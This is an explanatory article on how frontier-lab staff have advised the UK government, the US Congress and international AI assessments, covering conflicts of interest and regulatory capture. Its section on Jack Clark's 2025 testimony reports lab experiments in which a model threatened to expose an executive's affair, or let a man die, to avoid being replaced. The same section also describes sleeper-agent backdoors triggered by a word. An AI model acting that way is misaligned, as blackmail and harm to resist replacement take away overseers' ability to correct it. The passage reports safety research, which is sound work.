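# Frontier-lab safety researchers as expert sources for governments and international AI assessments

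## Why governments turned to AI companies for safety expertise

Since 2023, governments assessing how dangerous advanced AI might be have relied heavily on people who work, or recently worked, at the companies that build it. These people have testified to legislatures, joined government testing teams, and helped write or review international scientific assessments. They have seen systems and test results that outsiders have not. Many also have a salary, a shareholding or a hope of future work that could bias their advice.

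A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In October 2023, the British government's Office for Science (GO-Science) said that officials used "frontier AI" for models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, so the models covered by the term change as the technology advances. A lab safety researcher is someone a frontier lab employs to study or reduce the risks of its models. They might build tests for dangerous abilities, attack a model's safeguards to find weak points (red-teaming), or study how the model works inside (interpretability). Their job differs from those of executives, who run the company, and policy staff, who put its case to governments.

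### What the labs had and officials lacked

In June 2023 Ian Hogarth took charge of a new British government team, which ministers soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The department that housed it employed about 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) that only one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. Rajkumar had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April.

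Hogarth tracked progress by the team's combined years of frontier research experience, which passed 50 after eleven weeks and reached 150 by the end of October. Raising that total meant hiring people who had already done frontier research, and the early hires came from DeepMind and Microsoft as well as from non-profits and an academic centre.

Governments struggled to recruit AI researchers. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), Hogarth conceded that government could not match the labs' pay, and that the labs' prestige and the chance to learn there also attracted researchers. In *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, a summary of a *Science* paper by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, Eastwood reports that roughly 70% of people with a doctorate in AI were going into private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Only 0.7% of new AI PhDs in the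 United States and Canada took government jobs in 2021, and about 2% did in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Industry's share fell after 2022, but most of the difference went to universities. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the research organisation's director still called expertise inside government bodies "uncomfortably scarce", although GovAI trains people to fill that gap and so has some interest in pointing it out.

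Governments and universities were also short of computing power. By the time of the *Science* paper, companies were producing the largest model of the year 96% of the time, and their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In 2021 all US agencies outside the Defense Department together gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research, as much as Google had spent on DeepMind in 2019. The shortage affects oversight as well as discovery. Thompson pointed out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a different model and compare the two, which takes hardware. Britain responded by paying for a supercomputer, Isambard-AI, on which the taskforce could run its own experiments.

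Given time, governments can buy chips and hire staff, but they still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Before release, only the developer can run a model, and only the developer sees the internal test results unless it chooses to share them. In June 2023 several large companies promised the taskforce early and deeper access, which helped, but the companies still controlled that access. Companies have also disclosed less to the public. In a commentary on the 2026 AI Index, the United Nations University (UNU) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing basic facts such as dataset size and training time for some of their most resource-intensive models.

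In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that officials should not rely on companies "marking their own homework" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He added that even the developers did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of, and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. Both points limit the value of lab expertise. A safety researcher may know how well a model answers questions about pathogens but very little about who is trying to make them. The taskforce's advisory board accordingly included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, alongside AI researchers.

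Regulators in many fields depend on information held by those they regulate. *Seeking Truth for Power*, by Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, opens with a 1950 court opinion on the power to get information from those who are best able to provide it and least want to. People disagree about why governments came to know so little about AI in particular. In the Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, critics of the companies blame public-sector reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, which moved technology work to contractors and eroded the state's own skills. Those reforms explain much about government computing in general but less about frontier AI, where universities also fell behind. The critics make a stronger case that industry benefits when officials believe they cannot cope. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that no one in government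 could get AI right, and Hogarth later quoted the remark to reject it.

### Three roles and four kinds of expert

People from the labs have contributed to government work as witnesses, testers, and authors or reviewers of assessments. A witness answers a legislature's questions, usually in public. Legislators can press for detail but can check few of the answers. A tester runs experiments on models, either inside a government institute or at a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both company and government that usually works with access the company grants. An author or reviewer shapes a document that officials will later rely on. This influence is the hardest for outsiders to trace, because a finished text seldom shows who asked for which sentence.

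Several of the bodies that employ or consult these researchers date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) welcomed British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test advanced models. He also named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international report on the state of the science. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with ten companies to work together on safety testing, and *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) sets out the terms.

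That agreement turned pre-deployment evaluation, a technical practice, into a matter of public policy. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its public release. A tester might check whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, or whether a determined user can get it to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Companies set out their plans for these tests in safety frameworks, which state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model shows them. A framework is only as effective as the measures it relies on, and according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

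Four kinds of people fill the three roles, and arguments about "industry influence" often run them together.

- Company executives speak for the firm and answer for its commercial success. The critics in the Oxford Political Review object that governments have treated them as impartial authorities all the same. At Bletchley, on their account, officials and reporters gave chief executives nearly all their attention, although academics and civil society groups had also come.
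- Serving safety researchers know the models at first hand. They may disagree with their executives, but they still depend on the employer for their pay and for permission to disclose what they know.
- Former employees can usually speak more freely, though their knowledge ages and some keep shares or friendships. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, sat on the British taskforce's advisory board. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, joined its staff.
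- Some outside experts have never worked for a lab but need its models or its money. ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluator that became a partner of the taskforce, had already tested systems for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, whatever its staff think of them.

One person can fit more than one of these categories over a career. Heidy Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, while at OpenAI, and later led the taskforce's joint work with the security firm Trail of Bits.

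All four kinds can have a conflict of interest, which is a job, shareholding, grant or other tie that could bias an expert's judgment, whether or not it does. Disclosing a tie to a lab does not show that the advice was bad, and advice can be slanted even when there is no tie to disclose. The taskforce applied its department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy to every appointment, along with the standard civil service rules on what jobs people may take after they leave.

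### Advocates and honest brokers

Roger Pielke Jr's book *The Honest Broker* describes four ways in which scientists deal with politics. These categories are useful for describing what experts do with their expertise, which their ties alone do not reveal. A reviewer in American Scientist retold the book's plainest illustration, in which a visitor to town wants advice about dinner. A "pure scientist" explains what a healthy diet contains. A "science arbiter" waits, like a hotel concierge, for factual questions and answers them. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor towards one favourite restaurant, and an "honest broker" describes all of them.

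An issue advocate tries to narrow officials' choices, often to a single option, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen them. The word "honest" is slightly misleading, because an advocate may also be entirely truthful. If a legislator asks what to do about models that could help someone build a biological weapon, a safety researcher who recommends that each company publish a safety framework is acting as an advocate. A researcher acts as a broker by comparing that idea with licensing, legal liability and a government power to block release, and explaining the likely benefits and drawbacks of each.

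In *SERIES: Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later essay on the same framework, Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and criticizes only the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as if it were a finding. He warned in the book that advocacy often takes this form. Lab safety researchers face this risk because they can easily move from judging which dangers a test can measure to judging which dangers a law should cover, and a non-specialist may not notice the shift.

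Pielke also doubts that any individual can be an honest broker on a heated question, because nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases, and he thinks committees do it better. By that standard, it is more reasonable to expect an international panel to act as an honest broker than a lone witness. Yet the UK government's plan for Bengio's panel, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited it to summarising existing research and ruled out policy recommendations. That is closer to the arbiter's role. It protects the panel from being accused of advocacy, but leaves somebody else to set out the options.

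### When influence counts as capture

Critics of the companies' role often use the term "regulatory capture", which means steering public rules or bodies towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) accept that industry has a legitimate part in making policy but warn that its participation can still end in capture. Legitimate participation is hard to distinguish from capture.

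In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that an industry captures regulation only when its own deliberate action repeatedly turns the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that happens to suit companies does not qualify, because officials may have made a mistake or the rule may also serve the public. In the book's chapter "Detecting and Measuring Capture", Carpenter complains that generations of scholars have found agency decisions that matched an industry's wishes, but few have shown that capture produced the match.

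Two cases in the book show how evidence of capture can mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it contains only a prediction and doesn't show what the commission actually did. A century later the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust after paying to comply with it. He inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Perhaps they did, but inertia or public support for the rule would also explain why they stopped asking.

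The same difficulty arises with Bletchley. Sunak said that many people working on AI agreed that companies should not mark their own homework. Governments then set up testing institutes, which many lab safety researchers wanted but which a sensible government might have set up anyway. We therefore can't tell from their agreement which group influenced the other.

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted intentionally and strongly enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but think that finding capture where there is none is a far more common error. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the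 public worse off than it would be with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. A testing institute that companies have influenced may therefore still be worth having. It is unclear how common either kind of capture is, even in well-studied fields. In *Failure to Capture*, Scheffler argues that research on US rulemaking gives little guidance on how far businesses get the results they want.

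A test based on intent will miss information capture in the wider sense, which is influence gained by controlling the volume, complexity or supply of the information officials depend on. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) studied American pollution rules and described how well-funded parties can gain control of a decision by overwhelming an agency with technical material. Officials must consider everything they receive, poorer groups drop out, and the outcome favours those who can keep going. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when nobody means to manipulate them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this in written comments on American AI policy taken alone. With frontier models, though, officials are as likely to have too little information as too much, since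 the companies decide which test results anyone else sees.

Four questions follow from these standards, and they apply to a legislative hearing as well as to a scientific panel.

- **Who was in the room?** Witness lists, staff records and lists of reviewers usually supply the answer. Presence gives a company an opportunity to act, and proves no more than that.
- **Who controlled the text?** A reviewer can send a hundred comments and see a chair or a secretariat reject them all. The power to accept or refuse wording counts for more than the chance to suggest it.
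- **Whose evidence did the body use?** This question picks up the influence that Wagner describes, which needs no intent. A panel with no company members at all may still rest its conclusions on tests that only companies could run.
- **Whose proposals did it adopt, against what plausible alternative?** Without an alternative, every rule that companies like looks like a victory for them. The comparison has to be with something that officials could realistically have chosen and that would have served the public better, such as a legal right to inspect a model where a body settled for a company's promise of access.

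The question about alternatives matters most, because its answer provides the account of the public interest, and of the shift away from it, that Carpenter and Moss require. The other three questions help trace how a company could have caused that shift. Even clear answers to all four would not prove intent, which requires records of what the company was trying to achieve, such as letters, drafts or testimony from people who took part.

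## Testimony to the United States Congress

When a congressional committee holds a hearing, it invites a few witnesses, who submit written statements, speak briefly and then answer questions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified at Senate hearings in 2023, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified at a House hearing in 2025. Each legislator had only seven minutes a round at the Senate hearings and five at the House hearing. All three executives described tests that their companies had run on AI models, but legislators could not question the staff who had done the testing.

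### Altman's case for licensing

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee's transcript, records Altman saying that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, then its newest model, before releasing it. He said more powerful models would also need government intervention, and suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, asked whether an agency should issue the licences and be able to take them away, Altman agreed. He also supported independent audits and international standards, and cited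 the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. But OpenAI and IBM disagreed about what kind they wanted. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, proposed "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She opposed a new agency, which evidently surprised Graham, and conceded only that some AI tools might need a licence.

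The third witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies, also wanted an agency, preferably at Cabinet level. He differed from Altman mainly over trust. He told senators that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to asking for trust, and that nobody had reason to trust them given the money at stake. He wanted independent scientists to examine models before release. He also explained that outsiders could not easily check OpenAI's claims because the company had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, and a model that has seen a test question during training may simply remember the answer. Altman had just said that GPT-4 was more truthful, and better at refusing harmful requests, than any comparable model in wide use, but nobody else in the room could verify this.

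Altman did not emphasize the most extreme risks to the senators. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told them what was. This prompted Altman to say that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world", and that he thought this could happen in many ways.

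### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Amodei was much more specific when he testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), he set aside present harms such as bias and the more distant danger of autonomous systems to concentrate on biology, making an argument in three steps.

1. Making a biological weapon requires some knowledge that is in neither textbooks nor Google's search results, and the scarcity of that expertise helps to prevent attacks.
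2. Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts, and had found that existing AI tools could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably.
3. A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that they would supply all of them, so that many more people could carry out large-scale attacks.

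Biosecurity specialists outside Anthropic could judge the first step of Amodei's argument for themselves, but senators had to rely on him for the second. In his spoken testimony he did not name the experts, describe the tasks, give any scores or compare people using the model with people working without it. He said that all the government officials he had briefed found the results disquieting, but their reaction does not show what the results were. Anthropic had a good reason for discretion, since a list of the steps that a model can supply would help an attacker. The extrapolation was the weakest part of the argument. Amodei offered no measured trend to support the dates, and an attacker who got every missing piece of knowledge from a model would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

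He called the science of testing AI systems immature, and said that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without releasing it widely first. He still wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests run by third parties and by government national security experts. He also asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, because rules without good measurement would end up as a rubber stamp. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one took charge, as long as it acted fast.

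Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified beside him. Both professors were more concerned with losing control of AI systems, and neither brought separate evidence about biological weapons. Bengio said that human-level AI might arrive within a few years or a few decades. He asked for licences, independent audits, and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He also wanted non-profit laboratories, overseen by several countries, to research defences against rogue AI, to keep that work separate from making money.

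Russell's proposals would have burdened the companies most. He wanted the government to order any system off the market if it broke certain rules, for instance by copying itself or helping terrorists build biological weapons, and to keep it off until the developer could show that it would never do so again. This could put a company out of business, and Russell thought the threat would make developers work out how their systems function. He said the difficulty of controlling language models was no excuse. Amodei accepted recalls as a backstop for when tests missed something. Senators therefore heard a stricter alternative to the labs' proposals from a witness who did not work at a lab, which critics of industry testimony usually don't acknowledge.

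Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, also questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Amodei could not give an exact figure but agreed that press reports of $300 million and at least 10% sounded broadly correct, and added that Google controlled no board seats. Blumenthal said that industries often capture the agencies that regulate them, and proposed letting citizens sue AI companies as a check. Yet he had introduced the panel as "three true experts", and had described Anthropic in terms of its own stated goal of making AI that is helpful, honest and harmless.

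Senators repeated witnesses' forecasts imprecisely. Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he expected truly autonomous systems somewhat later. Bengio replied that the timing was very uncertain and could be a couple of decades.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

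These were the first two of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony, and argues that senators adopted the technology industry's way of thinking about AI. Leach listed each witness's affiliation and the interest they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into recurring themes and wrote memos on the ideas about AI that participants shared. Leach reports three such shared ideas.

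- **Tremendous benefits.** AI will help to cure diseases and solve climate change, so its present harms are worth bearing.
- **Inevitability.** Nobody can stop AI's development, so legislators can only respond to it.
- **AI nationalism.** American companies are building a technology that carries American values, and the country needs to stay ahead of China.

This method can show that an idea was present, but not how common it was. Leach doesn't report how often each idea came up and doesn't mention a second reader who coded the same passages independently. Leach also looked mainly for ideas that relied on faith in technological progress or on industry's version of the public interest. A senator who briefly praised AI but spent most of their time attacking the companies could still supply an example.

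Leach's figures for industry witnesses are also inconsistent. The abstract describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, while the main text gives the number of industry representatives as ten of sixteen, although 21 people testified. The paper's appendix names and labels all 21, and the table uses those labels but separates the frontier labs from other firms.

| Position when testifying | Witnesses | Number |
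|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of frontier labs | Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic) | 2 |
| Executives of other technology firms | Montgomery (IBM), Smith (Microsoft), Dally (Nvidia), Ahmed (Resemble AI), Colman (Reality Defender), Gupta (Deep Media) | 6 |
| Academics and researchers labelled partly industry | Marcus, Bengio, Mitchell | 3 |
| People labelled formerly industry | Toner, Saunders | 2 |
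| News and broadcasting representatives | Coffey, LeGeyt, Lynch | 3 |
| Academics with no industry label | Russell, Hartzog, Jarvis, Harris | 4 |
| State official | Scanlan | 1 |

Eight of the 21 witnesses, or 38%, came purely from the technology industry. Including the three with a partial industry label makes eleven, just over half, and including the two labelled formerly industry makes thirteen. None of these totals is ten. The first five hearings would have ten industry witnesses if Marcus and Bengio counted as industry, but those hearings had 17 witnesses in total, not 21.

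The firms also had different interests. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, while Reality Defender and similar companies sell deepfake detection and stand to gain from rules against deepfakes. Only two witnesses were working at frontier labs when they testified, or three if Microsoft, then a large investor in OpenAI, counts as one. All three were senior executives. The witnesses closest to lab safety researchers were former company employees who spoke for themselves at the last hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", in September 2024. The study therefore provides evidence about the technology industry as a whole, but very little about whether safety researchers inside the labs influenced senators.

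### Where the senators' ideas came from

Senators often voiced these ideas before the witnesses did, which suggests they had not learned them from the testimony. Leach quotes Durbin on AI's enormous potential as a sign that senators accepted industry claims, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the May hearing shows that he made the remark in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Blumenthal had already mentioned curing cancer and modelling the climate, and had said that safeguards would help the country lead the world and promote its democratic values. In July, Amy Klobuchar also spoke before the witnesses when she called for an "American way" of regulating, another of Leach's examples.

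Leach presents Cory Booker as repeating Nvidia's metaphor that the AI genie is out of the bottle, but Booker used it at the first hearing, before William Dally of Nvidia used it at the third. Leach also places Dally's remark about preserving America's lead at the first hearing. Dally did not attend that hearing, so his remark could not have prompted the similar ones Senator Chris Coons made there. Altman might have prompted them, since he called American leadership critical in his opening statement.

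Leach twice makes Blumenthal sound more credulous than he was. Leach cites Blumenthal's list of benefits, from curing cancer to stopping climate change, to show that senators drop the qualifications that industry witnesses attach. But in the Senate Judiciary Committee's July transcript, Blumenthal calls these "potentially productive uses" in the same sentence. Leach also interprets Blumenthal's comparison of AI to a gold rush as a belief that legislation could not meaningfully shape the technology. But at that hearing Blumenthal proposed licensing, outside testing and legal limits on some uses of AI.

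Blumenthal did dismiss one option without discussion. Bengio and Russell had both signed an open letter in 2023 asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. With both men in front of him, Blumenthal said that he did not think a pause was going to happen, and moved on to American jobs. Nobody asked them to defend the idea, and neither brought it up. A pause would have burdened the frontier labs far more than a testing requirement, so his dismissal is the best support in the hearings for Leach's view that a belief in inevitability narrowed the debate. It does not show that Blumenthal got this belief from industry, since he could see for himself that companies were racing.

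However, the order of speeches cannot rule out industry influence, because the companies were also talking to legislators in private. In May, Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". In July, he mentioned a conversation with Amodei about how Anthropic tested for biological dangers, and he had read all three witnesses' written statements before giving his opening remarks. An idea that seems to be a senator's own in a transcript may have come from an earlier meeting, and only calendars, staff emails and drafts could show whether it did.

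A change in what a senator proposes is better evidence of influence than a shared phrase. Blumenthal's opening statement in May called for testing, disclosure, access for researchers and legal liability, but did not mention licences. By July, licences for companies doing high-risk AI development came first in his list of possible rules. In between, Altman and Graham had both asked for licensing, with Graham taking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as his model, and Marcus had endorsed an agency. The May hearing probably helped to change Blumenthal's list, but Altman's influence cannot be separated from that of Graham and Marcus.

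The other possible example of testimony influencing legislation concerns Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Blumenthal said in July that witnesses' testimony had led him and Hawley to introduce a bill that would deny AI companies this protection, making them easier to sue. Altman had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection. But Blumenthal had listed Section 230 among Congress's past mistakes before Altman spoke, so the witnesses may only have confirmed what he already thought.

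### Clark and Anthropic's own experiments

Two years later the main subject was China. On 25 June 2025 Clark testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in a hearing transcribed as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The other witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Clark expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He argued that the United States had to win the race to build it and also make it safe.

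To illustrate the danger, Clark described an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers had it act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some versions, the model tried to avoid replacement by threatening to reveal the affair. He added that models from every major lab had behaved similarly in tests, that the situation was extreme and artificial, and that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use.

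Members of both parties asked Clark about this research. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, raised a newer experiment in which an AI called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced. He asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark said that Anthropic put its models through "edge-case scenarios" to study what they did and, when pressed, answered yes. No one asked how often this had happened, and without that number members could not tell whether the failure was rare or common.

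Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him. Clark told him not to, because AI companies do this safety research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with the government. Because the research is published, the public can expect to hear about such problems, but they may still be unsolved. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act normally for six months and then change. Clark replied that Anthropic's research had shown that a developer could build a "sleeper agent" into a model, which would behave well until a trigger word set it off and might then, for example, write insecure computer code. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a model for this. The research also shows that such sabotage is hard to detect. Clark did not say that anyone had found it in a Chinese model.

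To its credit, Anthropic had run these experiments and published the results, though they embarrassed it. Clark also used them to argue that American companies could manage such risks at home but nobody could manage them in China. He recommended tighter controls on chip exports to China, more federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by government agencies, above all the intelligence services. Wider government use would also bring business to companies like his. But he did not have to persuade this committee about China. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, had called for stricter export controls before any witness spoke, and Beall, who did not work for a lab, supported them too.

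Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, was more cautious about binding rules than Amodei had been. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that models should have to pass safety tests before release. Two years later, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark said it was too early. He said government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year, and could then consider whether voluntary testing was enough. The two statements are compatible if good tests did not yet exist, and Amodei had called the science immature. Still, Clark declined to endorse a requirement Anthropic had previously sought, even though the company expected transformative AI in about 18 months.

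Clark's answers on speed were inconsistent too. He told one member that he saw no trade-off so far between safety and winning the race, arguing that seat belts and airbags had helped the car industry grow. He later told Khanna that the question of mandatory checks showed how hard it was to weigh safety against moving quickly. On state law, he preferred a single federal framework but thought that states should stay free to act until there was one. This position lost him no support among safety advocates but did not suit members of Congress who wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

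Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, since members of its team had held influential roles at the funder Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark answered that the company wanted to win the race and make reliable technology, and employed people from many backgrounds. He did not describe any rule about disclosing ties or staying out of particular decisions. Hinson then turned to another witness.

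### The Senate turns to productivity

The Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on science, manufacturing and competitiveness, led by North Carolina Republican Ted Budd, held a hearing on AI in September 2025. The expertise came from the Trump administration itself, with White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios testifying about its AI plan, according to the committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*.

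On 3 March 2026, Senator Budd held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* promised that witnesses would "highlight real-world AI success stories". None of the four witnesses came from a frontier lab. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) lists an executive from Rad AI, which makes software for doctors; an executive from Siemens; a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics; and Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The Siemens executive reported that industrial AI had halved the time machines stood idle, and asked Congress to treat industrial AI differently from consumer AI. Muro complained that the country had missed its goal of doubling federal funding for AI research.

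Budd's opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI*, spoke of safer workplaces and earlier detection of cancer. He acknowledged that people worry about their jobs, their children and their communities. He warned that China might put AI to use across its economy faster than the United States, but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI. "Safety" in the hearing's title had little to do with what Amodei or Clark had meant by it.

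Two of Leach's three ideas, the great benefits of AI and the need to beat China, were therefore prominent at a hearing with no frontier-lab witness. Both are old themes in American politics, and many industries promote them. What the labs and academics such as Bengio and Russell had told senators about catastrophic risk was unfamiliar, but that subject did not come up at this hearing. If the 2023 testimony had permanently changed how the Senate thought about AI, the hearing should have shown some sign of it.

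The comparison is rough, because Budd's panel was a different subcommittee with different members, and the politics had changed. According to Legis1, Trump had revoked Biden-era orders on AI safety on his first day in office and had since put innovation ahead of regulation. The change of subject did not necessarily hurt the labs. They had asked for licences and mandatory tests in 2023, but a subcommittee looking for success stories was unlikely to impose either.

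## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests AI models, often before their public release. It shares its findings with the developers and officials and publishes some of them, but it cannot make rules or stop a release. Members of Congress could question Amodei and Clark about Anthropic's experiments but had no way to repeat them, whereas the institute can run its own tests. The British government hired some of the institute's senior staff from the labs whose models it would examine.

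### From taskforce to institute

In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature published in The Star, Sunak traced the institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He remembered them telling him that AI was improving at a pace that surprised even them, with profound consequences for government, jobs and national security. Sunak did not credit them with the idea of a government testing body, though Amodei asked the US Senate for something similar in July 2023.

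Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak announced it at Bletchley. Over the following months, according to the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, it recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, took on 23 new researchers and began testing models before release. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The official reason, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), was to stress national security and crime. The institute still studies alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended), a central concern of lab safety researchers.

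By 2026 the AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It could also raise more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. The New York Times put the government's total commitment at £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at the current rate. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British budget.

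### Staff from the labs

In the spring of 2026, people with lab experience held senior scientific and technical posts at the institute. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was chief technology officer and also advised the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ.

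Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would stay on as vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, so she did not go back to a lab. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

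A chief scientist can influence government more than a witness can, because a chief scientist helps decide which dangers officials measure. The institute studies whether models can help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, evade human control, or manipulate people. Amodei and Clark had described several of the same dangers to Congress, and staff from the labs may well have brought the labs' priorities with them. But GCHQ has its own reasons to worry about hackers, so the institute's interest in cyberattacks need not have come from the labs. The institute has also published a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, a finding unlikely to help AI companies sell their products.

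The advisory board has drawn more on the security services than on the labs. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists the seven people appointed in 2023. Three held national security posts: the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were a senior doctor, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano had previously worked at OpenAI. He also headed the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation arm, ARC Evals, was a partner of the taskforce he was advising. Bengio was still on the board in 2026.

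Hogarth, who now chairs the institute, is the clearest case of someone there giving up a financial tie to a lab. He was an early investor in Anthropic, and to avoid a conflict of interest he sold his stake after joining the government. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 the figure was heading for $900 billion, so he probably gave up a very large gain by selling.

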